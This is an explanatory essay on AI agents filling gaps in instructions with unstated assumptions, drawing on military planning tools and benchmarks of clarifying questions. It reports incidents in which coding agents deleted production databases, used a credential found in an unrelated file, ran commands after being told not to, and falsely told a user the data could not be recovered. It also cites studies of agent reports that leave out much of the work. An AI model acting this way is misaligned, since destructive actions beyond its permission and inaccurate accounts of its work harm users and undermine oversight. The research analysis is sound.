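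The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (copy hosted by Rentry). The agent was Claude Opus 4.6, running in a coding tool called Cursor. The agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it found a mismatch in its login credentials.

The agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, or block of storage, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It needed a token, which works like a password, and found one in an unrelated file. Its command took nine seconds and deleted both the live database and the backups, which Railway kept on the same volume.

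Crane's account mentions no instruction about what to do if a credential failed. The agent could have asked him or looked for a harmless fix. When Crane asked for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. It had not checked whether the live system used the same volume and had not read Railway's documentation.

Crane had made a false assumption too. He had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could delete data, because Railway gave no warning. If the agent had asked his permission to delete a volume, he would presumably have refused. But if it had asked only whether the token could affect the live database, he might well have given the wrong answer, like an officer who doesn't know where the next unit's area begins.

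Even a person approving each command would have had little chance of noticing the guess in time. They would have seen that the agent was about to delete a volume, but the command identified it by a code beginning "3d2c42fb", which didn't show whether it belonged to the staging environment or the live system. Railway's interface also didn't require confirmation. Crane wants such interfaces to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a reply to a text message.

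The agent also arguably broke a written rule. Its explanation quoted an instruction never to run destructive commands in git, a program that tracks changes to code, unless the user asked for them. The rule didn't literally cover deleting a storage volume, which isn't a git command, but an agent that considered the rule's purpose would have stopped. Crane treats the case as an agent ignoring its rules, and blames Cursor and Railway for relying on rules that nothing enforced.

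The explanation is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the agent gave it after the deletion, in answer to a question. A language model can write a plausible reason for an action whether or not that reason influenced it. Anything the agent wrote before the deletion would be better evidence, but Crane published only the command and the explanation.

At first, Crane had to restore a three-month-old backup. Railway later told Business Insider it had recovered the data and patched the part of its interface that accepted the command, according to VPNCentral's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds*.

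### When the order did state the limit

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was testing Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reported that this happened during a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent changes to live systems. Lemkin said he had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). Tom's Hardware reported that he discovered the deletion on the ninth day of his trial.

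Both accidents ended with a deleted database, but Lemkin had stated the relevant limit. The agent would have learned nothing new by asking a clarifying question. Cutting off its access to the live database would have prevented the deletion. Crane mentions a similar case from December 2025, in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands.

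After the deletion, the Replit agent falsely told Lemkin that he couldn't get the data back. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide describes a rollback that also reverses database changes. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked, according to the software blogger Vanlightly. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and said that the company had backups, Dhaka Stream reported. Anyone could have checked the agent's claim against the guide, so it was closer to a factual hallucination than to an assumption about what Lemkin wanted.

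Sometimes the false premise comes from the instructions. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models reached the systems of three real organizations after their instructions wrongly stated that they had no internet access. The models mostly treated these systems as part of the exercise. An assumption list could miss this kind of premise because it records only what the order did not supply.

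### What accident reports leave out

Accident reports can't show how often agents make wrong guesses. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page records one deletion on 24 April 2026, but nobody has published the number of similar tasks that agents finished safely that day. UnderSpecBench, whose tasks are modelled on documented incidents, does produce rates, but its designers made most of the prompts unclear on purpose.

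Accidents are also a poor guide to causes. PocketOS lost data because the agent guessed, somebody had left a powerful token in a file, Railway's interface accepted the command without confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume as the database. The company would have lost little or nothing if the token had worked only for web addresses, and much less if the backups had been somewhere else. Measuring how much the choice of model mattered would require repeating the task many times with a different model and everything else unchanged.

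The largest omission is probably the guesses that turned out to be right. If the volume had belonged only to the staging environment, the agent would have made the same guess and run the same command, but Crane would have had no reason to write about it and might never have known that the agent had guessed. A headquarters therefore can't tell from these reports whether such guesses go wrong one time in ten or one time in ten thousand.

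### What planning software shows the commander

Software that drafts military plans has to fill gaps too, and its design determines whether the commander sees how it filled them. Goecks and Waytowich (2024) built an early example, the planning assistant COA-GPT, at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory using OpenAI's GPT-4 models. "COA" stands for "course of action", the military term for a possible plan.

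The operator gave the model an objective, a description of the terrain, and the type and position of every friendly and enemy unit, and could add any planning assumptions the staff already had. The model's standing instructions contained short extracts from doctrine. The model then devised a strategy and gave each friendly unit one command, either to move to a point and fight anything on the way or to attack a particular enemy unit.

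The model had to fill in a fixed form with the plan's name, an overview and the list of commands. The overview had to explain why the plan was feasible, why its risks were acceptable, how it would achieve the objective and how it differed from other plans. The form had no entry for assumptions the model had added. For example, the prompt gave the enemy's positions but not whether the enemy would stay there. The model could include its guess in the overview, but nothing required it to. The commander reviewed a short summary and a map with arrows on it.

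Goecks and Waytowich tested the system in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II, where 16 friendly units had to cross a river by bridge and defeat 17 enemy units. A plan earned points for crossing bridges and destroying enemy units, and lost points for retreats and casualties. With text alone and no human help, the system outscored earlier AI methods on average. After two rounds of human feedback, its average score rose further, and the best version scored 3.4% below a human expert. But its plans lost more friendly units than the other methods did, possibly because each unit kept its first command throughout the battle.

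The feedback resembled a commander's response to a backbrief. The first message told the system to send both aviation units against the enemy's aviation, which the original objective hadn't mentioned. However, the researchers used the same two messages for every plan, so their test doesn't show whether a commander could spot a wrong premise by looking at the map.

The architecture that Park and colleagues proposed in April 2026 would infer more. The operator would supply the higher headquarters' order and incoming surveillance reports. A language model would extract the commander's intent and the stated tasks from the order, then work out implied tasks, such as securing a road so the unit can reach its objective. Other software would estimate where unseen enemy units are. According to the enemy doctrine in the paper's example, command posts are usually on high ground along the main line of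 attack, and artillery is behind hills.

The resulting map would show observed enemy units with solid lines and estimated ones with dashed lines. This simple way of revealing assumptions would also work for the crossing order, where the officer would see from a dashed five-kilometre circle that the boundary was not in the order.

The example mission analysis in Park and colleagues' paper has rows for tasks, purpose, constraints and the desired end state, but none for assumptions. An implied task would be labeled as implied, but nothing would mark a guessed start time as a guess. The enemy map would also feed into a simulated battle that estimates each plan's chance of success. If the simulation treated estimated units (dashed on the map) the same as confirmed ones (solid), a commander who saw only the percentage couldn't tell how much it depended on units that nobody had seen. Park and colleagues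 want the system to justify its predictions in a form that commanders can follow, which might help if the justification includes the estimated positions.

### The U.S. Air Force's experiments

The best-documented military trials are the U.S. Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), in which software teams build planning tools and test them with military personnel. The tools have included language models, agent-based data platforms and other kinds of machine learning, according to *Savaş alanında kararları yapay zeka mı verecek?*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Ekonomim. Some of the results therefore aren't evidence about language models.

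| Experiment | Task | People without the tools | With the tools | Quality of the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Accuracy similar to people's, but some plans not viable |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Plan operations across several domains | About 19 minutes; 48% of plans viable | Under a minute | 97% of plans viable for the best tool |
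| MASH, May 2026 | Identify objects, match capabilities to them and plan | One task in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six tasks in the same time | No figures yet |

The closest example to a military plan failing on an unstated assumption comes from the DASH-2 experiment. Major General Robert Claude, who helped lead it, gave the example of a tool that chose an infrared-guided weapon without taking account of cloud, which can block infrared sensors. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes him but doesn't say whether the tool had any weather data. If it had none, it was in effect assuming a clear sky, but if it had the data and failed to use it, the remedy would be different.

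The general offered that plan only as an illustration, and nobody dropped a bomb because of it. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that he described the errors as subtle rather than blatant, and notes that subtle errors take more expertise to correct. A plan that names a suitable weapon and a real target can look complete to a reviewer who isn't thinking about the weather.

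The number of plans makes review harder. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to Joint Base Langley-Eustis. That is about 300 solutions per problem, so an officer who spent one minute on each would need five hours to review one problem. The same account says that, in one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Someone would have to find the fault before making that change.

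In DASH-3, the best tool produced viable and tactically valid plans 97% of the time, compared with 48% for the human participants. This comparison overstates the tool's advantage. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the program, told Breaking Defense that the organizers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems and put them under pressure (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, 2026). One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.

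People and tools received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which included the commander's intent and spreadsheets of missile performance. But the developers of the best tool had first standardized the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages into a form it could use. They may have settled some ambiguous details as they did so. A headquarters that gave the tool an order without this preparation might get worse plans. Ohlund also said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action was only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force could carry out.

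The 97% doesn't show that developers had solved the cloud problem either. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, explains that the simulation couldn't fully include weather, and organizers introduced effects such as closed airfields and delays by hand. Henley also quotes Ohlund saying his team saw no hallucinations, but an unchecked assumption of clear skies might not count as a hallucination.

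The May 2026 experiment, called Multi-DASH or MASH, connected three tools from different companies. One identified objects in the incoming data, another matched available capabilities to them, and the third generated plans. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reports large gains in speed, but the analysis is still under way.

In a chain like this, one tool's guess can be passed to the next as fact. If the first tool guesses that a vehicle is hostile and passes on only the word "hostile", the planning tool receives no indication that the label is a guess. Subordinate staffs face a similar problem when a higher headquarters doesn't label its assumptions. The Air Force's connecting software carries metadata, or information about the data, between the tools. Developers could use this metadata to record which labels are uncertain, though DefenseScoop doesn't say whether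 they do.

### Staff colleges and military networks

Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College that used language models to speed up and deepen the analysis of courses of action. Hauck's *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* (2026) reports that groups of students in a November 2025 exercise at the college met to check an AI system's predictions of how the enemy would react. Such meetings could expose an unstated assumption, as a face-to-face handover between planning cells can.

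Students at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College have also used a language model in several planning exercises. War on the Rocks argues from their experience that staffs need to change how they work for such tools to be useful. One change might be to decide who is responsible for questioning the model's premises.

Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026) describes another exercise at the Army college, in which a language model played the higher headquarters. Instructors could use the same setup to issue orders with known gaps, then count how often students and planning agents ask about the gaps.

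Some systems are already in use outside exercises. Park and colleagues cite a report that the U.S. military has integrated Claude into its Maven Smart System, where it helps analyse intelligence and prioritize potential targets. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page for military planners, uses results from Thunderforge, a Defense Department project at the U.S. commands for the Pacific and Europe, to promote agents. The 36% is the company's own figure and measures speed, not accuracy. More tools may follow. According to ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, the Air Force designed DASH so that successful tools could move to classified networks.

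No published test appears to measure how often an agent makes unstated assumptions when it carries out an operational order, though armed forces may have run such tests and kept the results secret. The share of valid plans is a poor substitute because, in a scenario with clear skies, evaluators could mark the infrared weapon as a valid choice without learning that the tool had ignored the weather.

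## Experiments on clarifying questions

Nobody answered the agents in AM-Bench, so the value of an answer had to be estimated. In other researchers' experiments, agents could get answers, usually from a second language model playing the user. The answers mostly help, but agents seldom ask unless told to, and even with answers they rarely do as well as agents given complete instructions from the start.

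### Software repairs with an informed user

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used 500 reports of real software problems, each detailed enough for an engineer to work from. GPT-4o wrote a shortened version of every report, often dropping the error messages and code samples. Coding agents then tried to fix each problem in three settings: with the full report, with the short report and no chance to ask questions, and with the short report and a simulated user they could question. GPT-4o also played the user, with access to the full report and the locations of the files that needed changing. When a question went beyond these, it replied that it didn't have the information.

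Answers raised the share of problems solved by up to 74% in relative terms over the silent setting. At that maximum, a model that fixed 20 problems in 100 without asking would fix about 35 with answers. With answers, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports, compared with 59% for DeepSeek-v2 and 54% for Llama 3.1 70B. AM-Bench's estimates assumed a full recovery, so they were probably too high.

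The researchers got these results only by requiring the agents to ask questions. When the agents had short reports and no instruction about questions, they almost never asked. The 74% therefore measures the benefit of answers to an agent that has to ask, and a headquarters that only allowed questions might gain much less. The recoveries in *LHAW* need similar caution, because its agents were prompted to ask for any missing details and warned that an automatic grader would check their work.

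The questions varied a lot in quality. The two Claude Sonnet models explored the code first, then asked roughly four questions about things the code couldn't reveal. Qwen 3 Coder asked roughly six, including some about where to find a file. It often searched for the file even after the user had told it the location, and it solved slightly fewer problems when it had been given the location (52%) than when it hadn't (55%). DeepSeek often asked questions that were too technical for the user to answer, while Llama often asked ones that were too general, such as whether any workarounds existed.

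An agent that suspects a gap but can't identify it may be tempted to ask a general question. At the northern crossing, it might ask the officer, "Are there any limits I should know about?" The officer then has to notice the missing boundary. A specific question, such as "May the drones fly beyond the far bank?", is much easier to answer.

### Telling complete requests from incomplete ones

In a second experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues randomly gave agents either a full or a short report and made asking optional. They told the agent in a neutral prompt that it could ask if anything was unclear, and in a stronger one that asking was critical to success.

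| Model | Asked about full reports (neutral) | Failed to ask about short reports (neutral) | Asked about full reports (strong) | Failed to ask about short reports (strong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% | 44% | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | 81% | 36% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0% | 97% | 6% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 30% | 31% | 4% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% | 57% | 93% | 6% |
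| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Only two models told the reports apart well. Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly 89% of the time with the strong prompt, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 did so 84% of the time with a prompt of intermediate strength. Guessing would have scored 50%. The short reports were much shorter, so the difference should have been easy to see.

The instruction "ask if you are unsure" made Llama ask about nearly everything and DeepSeek ask about almost nothing, and it had no effect on Qwen. A headquarters therefore can't assume that the instruction will work as intended.

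All six models date from 2024 or 2025 and have since been superseded, so the table is a poor guide to how often a current agent would ask. The experiment also counted only questions asked in the first three turns. An agent that spent those turns looking for the answer, as recommended in the third section for checks that take little effort, could appear to have missed the gap.

### A separate component that looks for gaps

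In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) changed the software around the model instead of rewording the prompt. One component looks for missing information, and another writes and runs the code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the OpenHands harness, this arrangement solved 69.4% of a set of shortened software problems, compared with 61.2% for a standard single agent. It asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones.

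A gain of about eight problems in every hundred is useful, and dividing the work makes sense, because a component that only looks for gaps doesn't have to put something in every field. But the comparison is between two complete designs, so some of the gain could come from extra computation rather than better questions. Two components built on the same model may also share its assumptions.

*CONTRA* (2026), a paper that proposes a rival method, reports that the *Ask or Assume?* approach often misses necessary questions because it still relies on the model to decide whether to ask. CONTRA searches widely for possible questions, then filters out the unnecessary ones. Its developers compared it with three other methods on agents built with GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and allowed each method five questions per task. For all four agents, CONTRA had the best balance of asking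 necessary questions and avoiding needless ones. New methods commonly win their developers' own comparisons, so an independent test would be more convincing. Still, the result suggests that the problem persists in newer models.

### Where asking helped and where it did harm

In *DRIFT-BENCH*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put four kinds of fault into requests that agents could otherwise handle. They ran the faulty requests twice, once without letting the agents ask questions and once with a simulated user who knew the original request. With the simulated user, the agents could ask for a missing value, offer a choice of meanings, propose an alternative, seek confirmation of a risky step or report an obstacle.

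On operating-system and database tasks, the answers helped with every kind of fault. The averages below cover six models, which succeeded 83% of the time with the original requests. (They leave out GPT-5.2, because the paper gives two different sets of results for it without questions.)

| Fault in the request | What it might look like at the crossing | Success without questions | Success with questions |
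|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear goal | Warn of traffic, or hold it back? | 47% | 57% |
| False premise | The order relies on a drone that has moved to another unit | 49% | 58% |
| Missing or wrong value | No end time | 40% | 59% |
| Ambiguous wording | "The crossing", where there are two | 45% | 60% |

Clarifying questions helped most when an order was missing a value, perhaps because the answer is a single fact that the agent can put straight into a command. They helped about half as much when the goal was unclear. When an officer explains the purpose of the mission, the agent still has to interpret the explanation.

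Letting agents ask clarifying questions made them worse at tasks that used outside services through an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another). Their success rate fell by about 25 percentage points when the wording was ambiguous. Bao and colleagues found that after switching to conversation, agents often wrote badly formatted tool calls, so the services rejected requests that the same agents had previously got right. Other agents mistook technical errors for ambiguity and gave up.

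The models also had less to gain from asking questions on these tasks. Without questions, ambiguous wording had reduced success by only 13% on average, and three of the seven models had done slightly better with it than with the original wording. Asking questions therefore did more harm than the ambiguous wording did.

A drone-scheduling system is probably more like an outside service than a database the agent can explore. If so, a headquarters should check that the agent can still write a valid schedule after a conversation with the officer. If it can't, developers can probably fix the problem in software, for example by having a program check the format of each tool call.

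Timing was a more serious problem. In the operating-system and database tasks that involved high-risk tools and had a false premise or a missing value, agents used such a tool before any effective clarification about 71% of the time.

### Search agents that asked

In July 2026, The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching* reported that agents that searched and then asked the user succeeded 93.4% of the time, compared with 56.5% for agents that guessed directly. Agents that searched repeatedly and then guessed did worst, at 51.9%.

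For *When Search Agents Should Ask*, Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) wrote 211 research questions, mostly in Chinese, that take several steps to answer and together contain 463 ambiguous points. One question asks about a particular company's award-winning game, but the company has made two such games. An agent that picks the wrong one can still correctly find that game's publisher and continue, so every later step looks sound but leads to the wrong answer.

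The 93.4% pass rate is for single ambiguous steps. The best model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, answered only 43.1% of whole questions correctly when given no hint that they might be ambiguous.

The comparison also doesn't prove that asking caused the gain, because the agents chose when to ask. They may have asked mainly at easier steps, where the two candidates were obvious and one clue was enough to choose between them. If an agent asks only at steps where it would have guessed right 80% of the time, and it passes 93% of them, asking has added 13 percentage points. Comparing that 93% with its guesses at harder steps could show a difference of 37 points. The low figure for repeated searching has the same problem, since agents probably search more when a step is hard.

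Tao and colleagues compared nine models on the same 146 ambiguous steps and found the advantage of asking within every model, so it can't arise only because better models ask more. But each model could still have asked at the easier steps. To isolate the effect of asking, researchers would have to decide at random where an agent may ask.

In the paper's closest equivalent to such a test, researchers changed the prompt to tell ten models to watch for ambiguity and ask when necessary. The average number of questions per task roughly doubled, from 0.55 to 1.05, and the share of whole questions answered correctly rose from 28.6% to 33.7%. That gain of about five points is a better guide to how much the instruction helps than the increase in questions. Claude Opus 4.7 asked more but did slightly worse overall.

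Good answers almost certainly help, because the simulated user's clue was designed to settle the ambiguity. When the researchers removed all ambiguity from the questions, five models improved by 27 to 40 points. The prompt produced only a small part of that improvement, partly because the agents still asked about fewer than half of the ambiguous points.

Agents detected factual errors more easily than descriptions that fit several things. A search for a country with a made-up nickname finds nothing, so the agent can tell something is wrong, but a search for an award-winning game returns a plausible result. Similarly, an agent would probably question an order to screen a bridge that isn't on the map, but it might not question an order to screen "the bridge" if it had already found one.

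### People leave ambiguities alone too

People don't ask about every ambiguity, so it would be unfair to expect agents to. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, studied 100 conversations in which one person told another how to build a structure in the video game Minecraft. The conversations contained 40 phrases, such as "that" or "the red end", that could refer to more than one thing. The researchers found only one question from a builder near any of these phrases.

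The builders were willing to ask questions. About three quarters of the conversations contained at least one clarifying question, usually about the task itself, such as which colour to use or which way the blocks should face. Many of the ambiguous phrases did no harm. If the instructor says "that's perfect", for example, it hardly matters which blocks "that" refers to.

Builders also often acted first and then asked, "like that?" One builder misread "the previous one", placed a block in the wrong position and had to correct it. This is sensible when the other person is watching and a block takes a second to move. An officer could supervise drones over the near bank in the same way, but asking afterwards would be too late if a drone had already crossed a border.

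At 16 ambiguous references to objects or places, the human builders asked no relevant questions, and the language model Llama 3.3 70B asked five. This doesn't show that models are more careful than people, because the models were prompted to include a question whenever an instruction might be unclear, one person judged which questions were relevant, and there were only 16 cases.

Human questioning habits may be a poor template for agents. In *Asking the Right Question at the Right Time*, Testoni and Fernández (2024) compared when people asked questions in a drawing game with when a model was uncertain. They concluded that training a model on people's decisions to ask may not be the best way to resolve the model's own uncertainty, and built an agent that asks when it is unsure. For example, an agent may need to ask what "screen" means even though an infantry officer may not.

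### What developers tell their models

AI developers' published rules generally favour proceeding unless a mistake would be serious. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave, and the 2025 versions call for them to make a safe guess where possible, state their assumptions and ask when appropriate. OpenAI's prompting guides for developers give similar advice.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, addresses long tasks more directly. Because waiting for a person can take a lot of time, Anthropic wants Claude to look for a way to ask its question while it keeps working, or to make its choices clear and easy to reverse. Anthropic thinks pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile just before a potentially destructive action.

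These rules resemble the formula for deciding when to ask, and they would suit much of a staff's routine work. But they depend on the agent recognizing both the gap and the danger, and agents in UnderSpecBench paid little attention to the danger. How often an agent asks depends on its harness as well as the developer's rules.

### Too many questions

An agent that asks about everything would never guess silently, but officers would soon stop reading its messages. The number of needless questions depends on how many orders have gaps. If 10 orders in 100 had a serious gap, an agent with Claude Sonnet 3.5's best error rates would ask about 9 of those 10 and about 22 of the 90 complete orders. An agent with Claude Sonnet 4's error rates would ask about 8 of the 10 and only 3 of the complete orders. The second agent would miss one more gap, but most officers would probably prefer it.

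Agents can also ask needless questions before a useful one. In an example from *ClarEval* (2026), a test of coding agents, a user wants a program to "organize" a list. One model immediately asks whether this means sorting and in which order. Another first asks about side issues and takes three turns to reach the sorting order. A third sorts the list in ascending order without asking.

The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it asks. Qwen3.6-Max asked only 0.07 questions per task in the experiment by Tao and colleagues, but about 95% of its questions were on target. MiniMax-M2.7 asked nearly nine times as often, and only 61% of its questions led to progress. Training might improve both how often agents ask and how useful their questions are. *HiL-Bench* had some success with rewarding necessary questions, and *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents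 with Information Gain* proposes rewarding questions that reduce the agent's uncertainty about what the user wants.

### When the commander can't answer

The simulated users in these experiments were unusually helpful. In *Ambig-SWE*, the user had the full report, and in the search experiment, it had a prepared clue for each ambiguous point. *ICAE-Bench*, a test in which coding agents build whole projects from vague requests, uses hidden records of the requirements. All of the simulated users replied at once, whereas a commander may be busy with another battle.

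*ClarEval* checked its simulated user by comparing the user's decisions about whether a question asked about the missing detail with those of a language-model judge. The two agreed in 193 of 200 cases. This shows that the simulated user can recognize a good question, but not that a real person would know the answer.

Bao and colleagues gave their simulated users five personalities. Averaged over seven models, agents succeeded 70% of the time with hurried, impulsive users, 67% with logical ones and 57% with those who avoided giving details. Agents may therefore have less trouble with a busy officer who still replies than with an evasive one.

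Users with another of the five personalities lack confidence and return decisions to the agent with replies such as "What do you think would work best here?" Agents succeeded 65% of the time with these users, but even these users had the original request and steered the agent towards it. An officer who has never considered how far beyond the river the drones should fly can't do that. If the officer replies, "Whatever you think best," the agent's five-kilometre circle becomes an approved boundary, although nobody with a map of the neighbouring unit's area has looked at it.

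Researchers could test this by giving the simulated user an incomplete or outdated version of the order and counting how often the agent accepts a wrong answer, checks it against other records, or asks someone more likely to know.

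## Requiring a written list of assumptions before execution

An officer can correct a five-kilometre circle only if he or she knows that the agent chose it. An assumption list would show this by recording in writing, before execution, every premise of the plan that the order did not supply. The officer reads and corrects the list, then lets the agent go ahead.

A headquarters could produce a list of an agent's assumptions in at least five ways. The agent can write down its own assumptions, or it can fill in a form with required fields. A program can trace every value in the plan to the order or a database. Several agents can plan separately so that someone can compare the results, or a second model can review the first one's plan. Each method misses some assumptions, and most tests of these methods come from software work.

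### Asking the agent for its own list

The simplest method is to add a sentence to the agent's standing instructions, such as "Before you change anything, list every premise that the order does not state." The agent drafts its plan and writes the list, and the harness holds the plan until the officer has read the list. The list omits any premise that the agent doesn't identify as its own.

*AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) tested how well language models list the assumptions in computer programs. For example, a request to find two numbers that add up to a target doesn't specify whether the program should return the numbers or their positions. In preliminary runs on 30 tasks, a plain request for a list of assumptions scored 0.41 on F1, which combines the share of real assumptions that the model found with the share of its entries that were real (a perfect score is 1). A structured prompt scored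 0.59. It asked for every decision that the original request did not require, with a realistic alternative to each, and then for a record in a fixed format.

Listing the alternatives would also help an officer see what they have to decide. "Five kilometres around the crossing" looks like a technical setting unless the list adds "rather than the near bank only."

An agent that isn't asked to list its assumptions will probably reveal much less. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) studied 5,851 real sessions with coding agents, containing 355,942 tool calls. The agents' reports mentioned about one action in eleven, and a reader with only the report could recover about a fifth of the log. The reports were equally full whether or not the session later needed human correction, so a supervisor couldn't use their length as a warning. The further the work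 departed from the agent's original plan, the more the report tended to resemble the plan rather than the work.

A summary is supposed to leave things out, so these figures don't show that the agents were hiding anything. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) found little outright deception in its tests of fourteen agent configurations. In 12 runs, most configurations never reported a job as done after taking a shortcut, and two did so twice. Officers will probably encounter omissions more often than deception.

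### Research agents that stated their assumptions

In a test called UNDERSPEC-DR, Wen and colleagues also looked at what research agents write when a question lacks scope, technical terms, preferences, or all three. A language model sorted the responses by whether the agent asked the user, stated an assumption and carried on, or showed no awareness of the gap. The model's labels agreed closely with human labels on a sample of about 192 responses.

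These are the results on two of the three question sets when all three kinds of detail were removed:

| Agent | Question set | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | ResearchQA | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | ResearchQA | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | ResearchQA | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |
| DR Tulu | DeepResearch Bench | 1.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% |
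| GPT-5.4 with tools | DeepResearch Bench | 12.6% | 32.6% | 54.7% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | DeepResearch Bench | 2.0% | 18.0% | 80.0% |

In 34 of the 36 combinations of agent, question set and type of omission, the agent most often showed no awareness that something was missing. Both exceptions came from DR Tulu on DeepResearch Bench.

In three of the four types of omission, the answers that stated assumptions lost more quality than the answers that showed no awareness of the omission. This doesn't show that stating an assumption does harm, even though it seems to suggest that agents should leave their assumptions unstated.

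Nobody corrected the assumptions. One question concerned the trapping nets of the fungus *Duddingtonia flagrans*. When the researchers replaced the name with "a fungus", DR Tulu generated a statement that it was interpreting the term in two different systems, and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. A biologist who read that statement could have supplied the name in seconds.

The agents chose when to state an assumption, so the comparison has the same flaw as the one between search agents that asked and those that guessed. Wen and colleagues suggest that the gaps the agents missed may have been mild enough to fill by inference, while the ones they mentioned were harder. The harder gaps could account for the larger losses, even if writing the assumptions down had no effect. To measure the effect, researchers would have to randomly choose which runs must state their assumptions, and let a person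 reply.

### A form with compulsory entries

A form sets the topics the agent must cover. After the agent reads the order, the harness gives it a form with fields for purpose, timing, boundaries and forces. The agent fills in each field and tags the value with its source. A program rejects the form if any field or tag is blank, and copies every value that didn't come from the order or a current record onto the assumption list.

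*SAP* (2026), a method for generating training data, has tags that would suit this purpose. They record whether each input to a tool call came from the user, an earlier tool's output, the system's starting state or the model itself. Another tag marks fallback values, which are used when the proper source is unavailable. The five-kilometre radius would get the tag for values that the model created. *SAP* applies these tags to training examples, not to a working agent's plans.

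The form has to accept "unknown" as an answer. If it required an end time, it would lead the agent to invent one, as the scheduling tool does.

*Solver Agent* (2026) describes a theoretical physics system that keeps a similar record. Before deriving anything, the system must write down how it interprets the problem, which conventions it will use and where it expects the result to hold. Later steps cite the entries they depend on. If a military plan worked this way, each flight over the far bank would cite the boundary entry, and an officer who struck out that entry would cancel those flights. The paper notes that the system may still make a choice without recognizing it.

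A form also misses anything outside its headings. Headings for purpose, timing, boundaries and forces would not have prompted the Air Force's planning tool to mention clouds. The agent might also record the wrong source for an assumption. For instance, it might find its own earlier guess in the log and label it as the officer's instruction.

Changes to orders create another difficulty. *SpecPath* (2026) proposes, as a hypothesis, that coding agents keep a ledger that records each requirement's identity, scope and status, such as active, superseded or cancelled. The ledger could show an officer that a fragmentary order had replaced the boundary in the parent order.

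Officers could use a form themselves before sending the order. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) offers software developers 40 practices for stating their expectations explicitly, so they can find gaps before an agent fills them. It warns that once the code exists, it is hard to tell which assumptions came from the developer. It would also be hard to tell which assumptions in a finished flight schedule came from the officer.

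### A test of planning before acting

Some evidence that structure helps comes from data preparation, which means turning raw files into tables people can analyse. *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, by Chen and Arifuzzaman, introduces DiscRun-Bench, a test built from ten groups of such tasks, each with traps in the data. In one, every row of a file lists all the companies in a stock index on a given date. An agent that expected one company per row could extract only the first and still produce a normal-looking table.

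A program checked the finished data and searched the agent's written answer for keywords showing that the agent had warned the user about the trap. An agent could therefore get credit for the warning even if its figures were wrong.

The researchers then put Claude Haiku 4.5 through a four-stage cycle. In the planning stage, the model read the task and wrote down the goals, the likely input files and the topics its answer should cover. It then did the work. Next, a model and a format checker examined the result, and the last stage either sent back corrections or flagged the task for a person.

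With this cycle, the share of traps that Haiku mentioned rose from 74% to 90%, and its average task score rose from 0.71 to 0.90. The planning stage accounted for 57% of the gain in score, and the retry after checking accounted for only 6%. Most of the rest came from software that accepted answers in a slightly wrong format, a change unrelated to assumptions.

The 90% includes tasks whose instructions contained a hint about the trap. Without a hint, the share rose from 57% to 74%, so Haiku still didn't mention about a quarter of the traps. Without the cycle, it missed only 1 of 19 traps involving units of measurement, but all 18 in which the supplied documentation described the wrong format. By analogy, an agent might point out a missing time zone and still trust an outdated roster.

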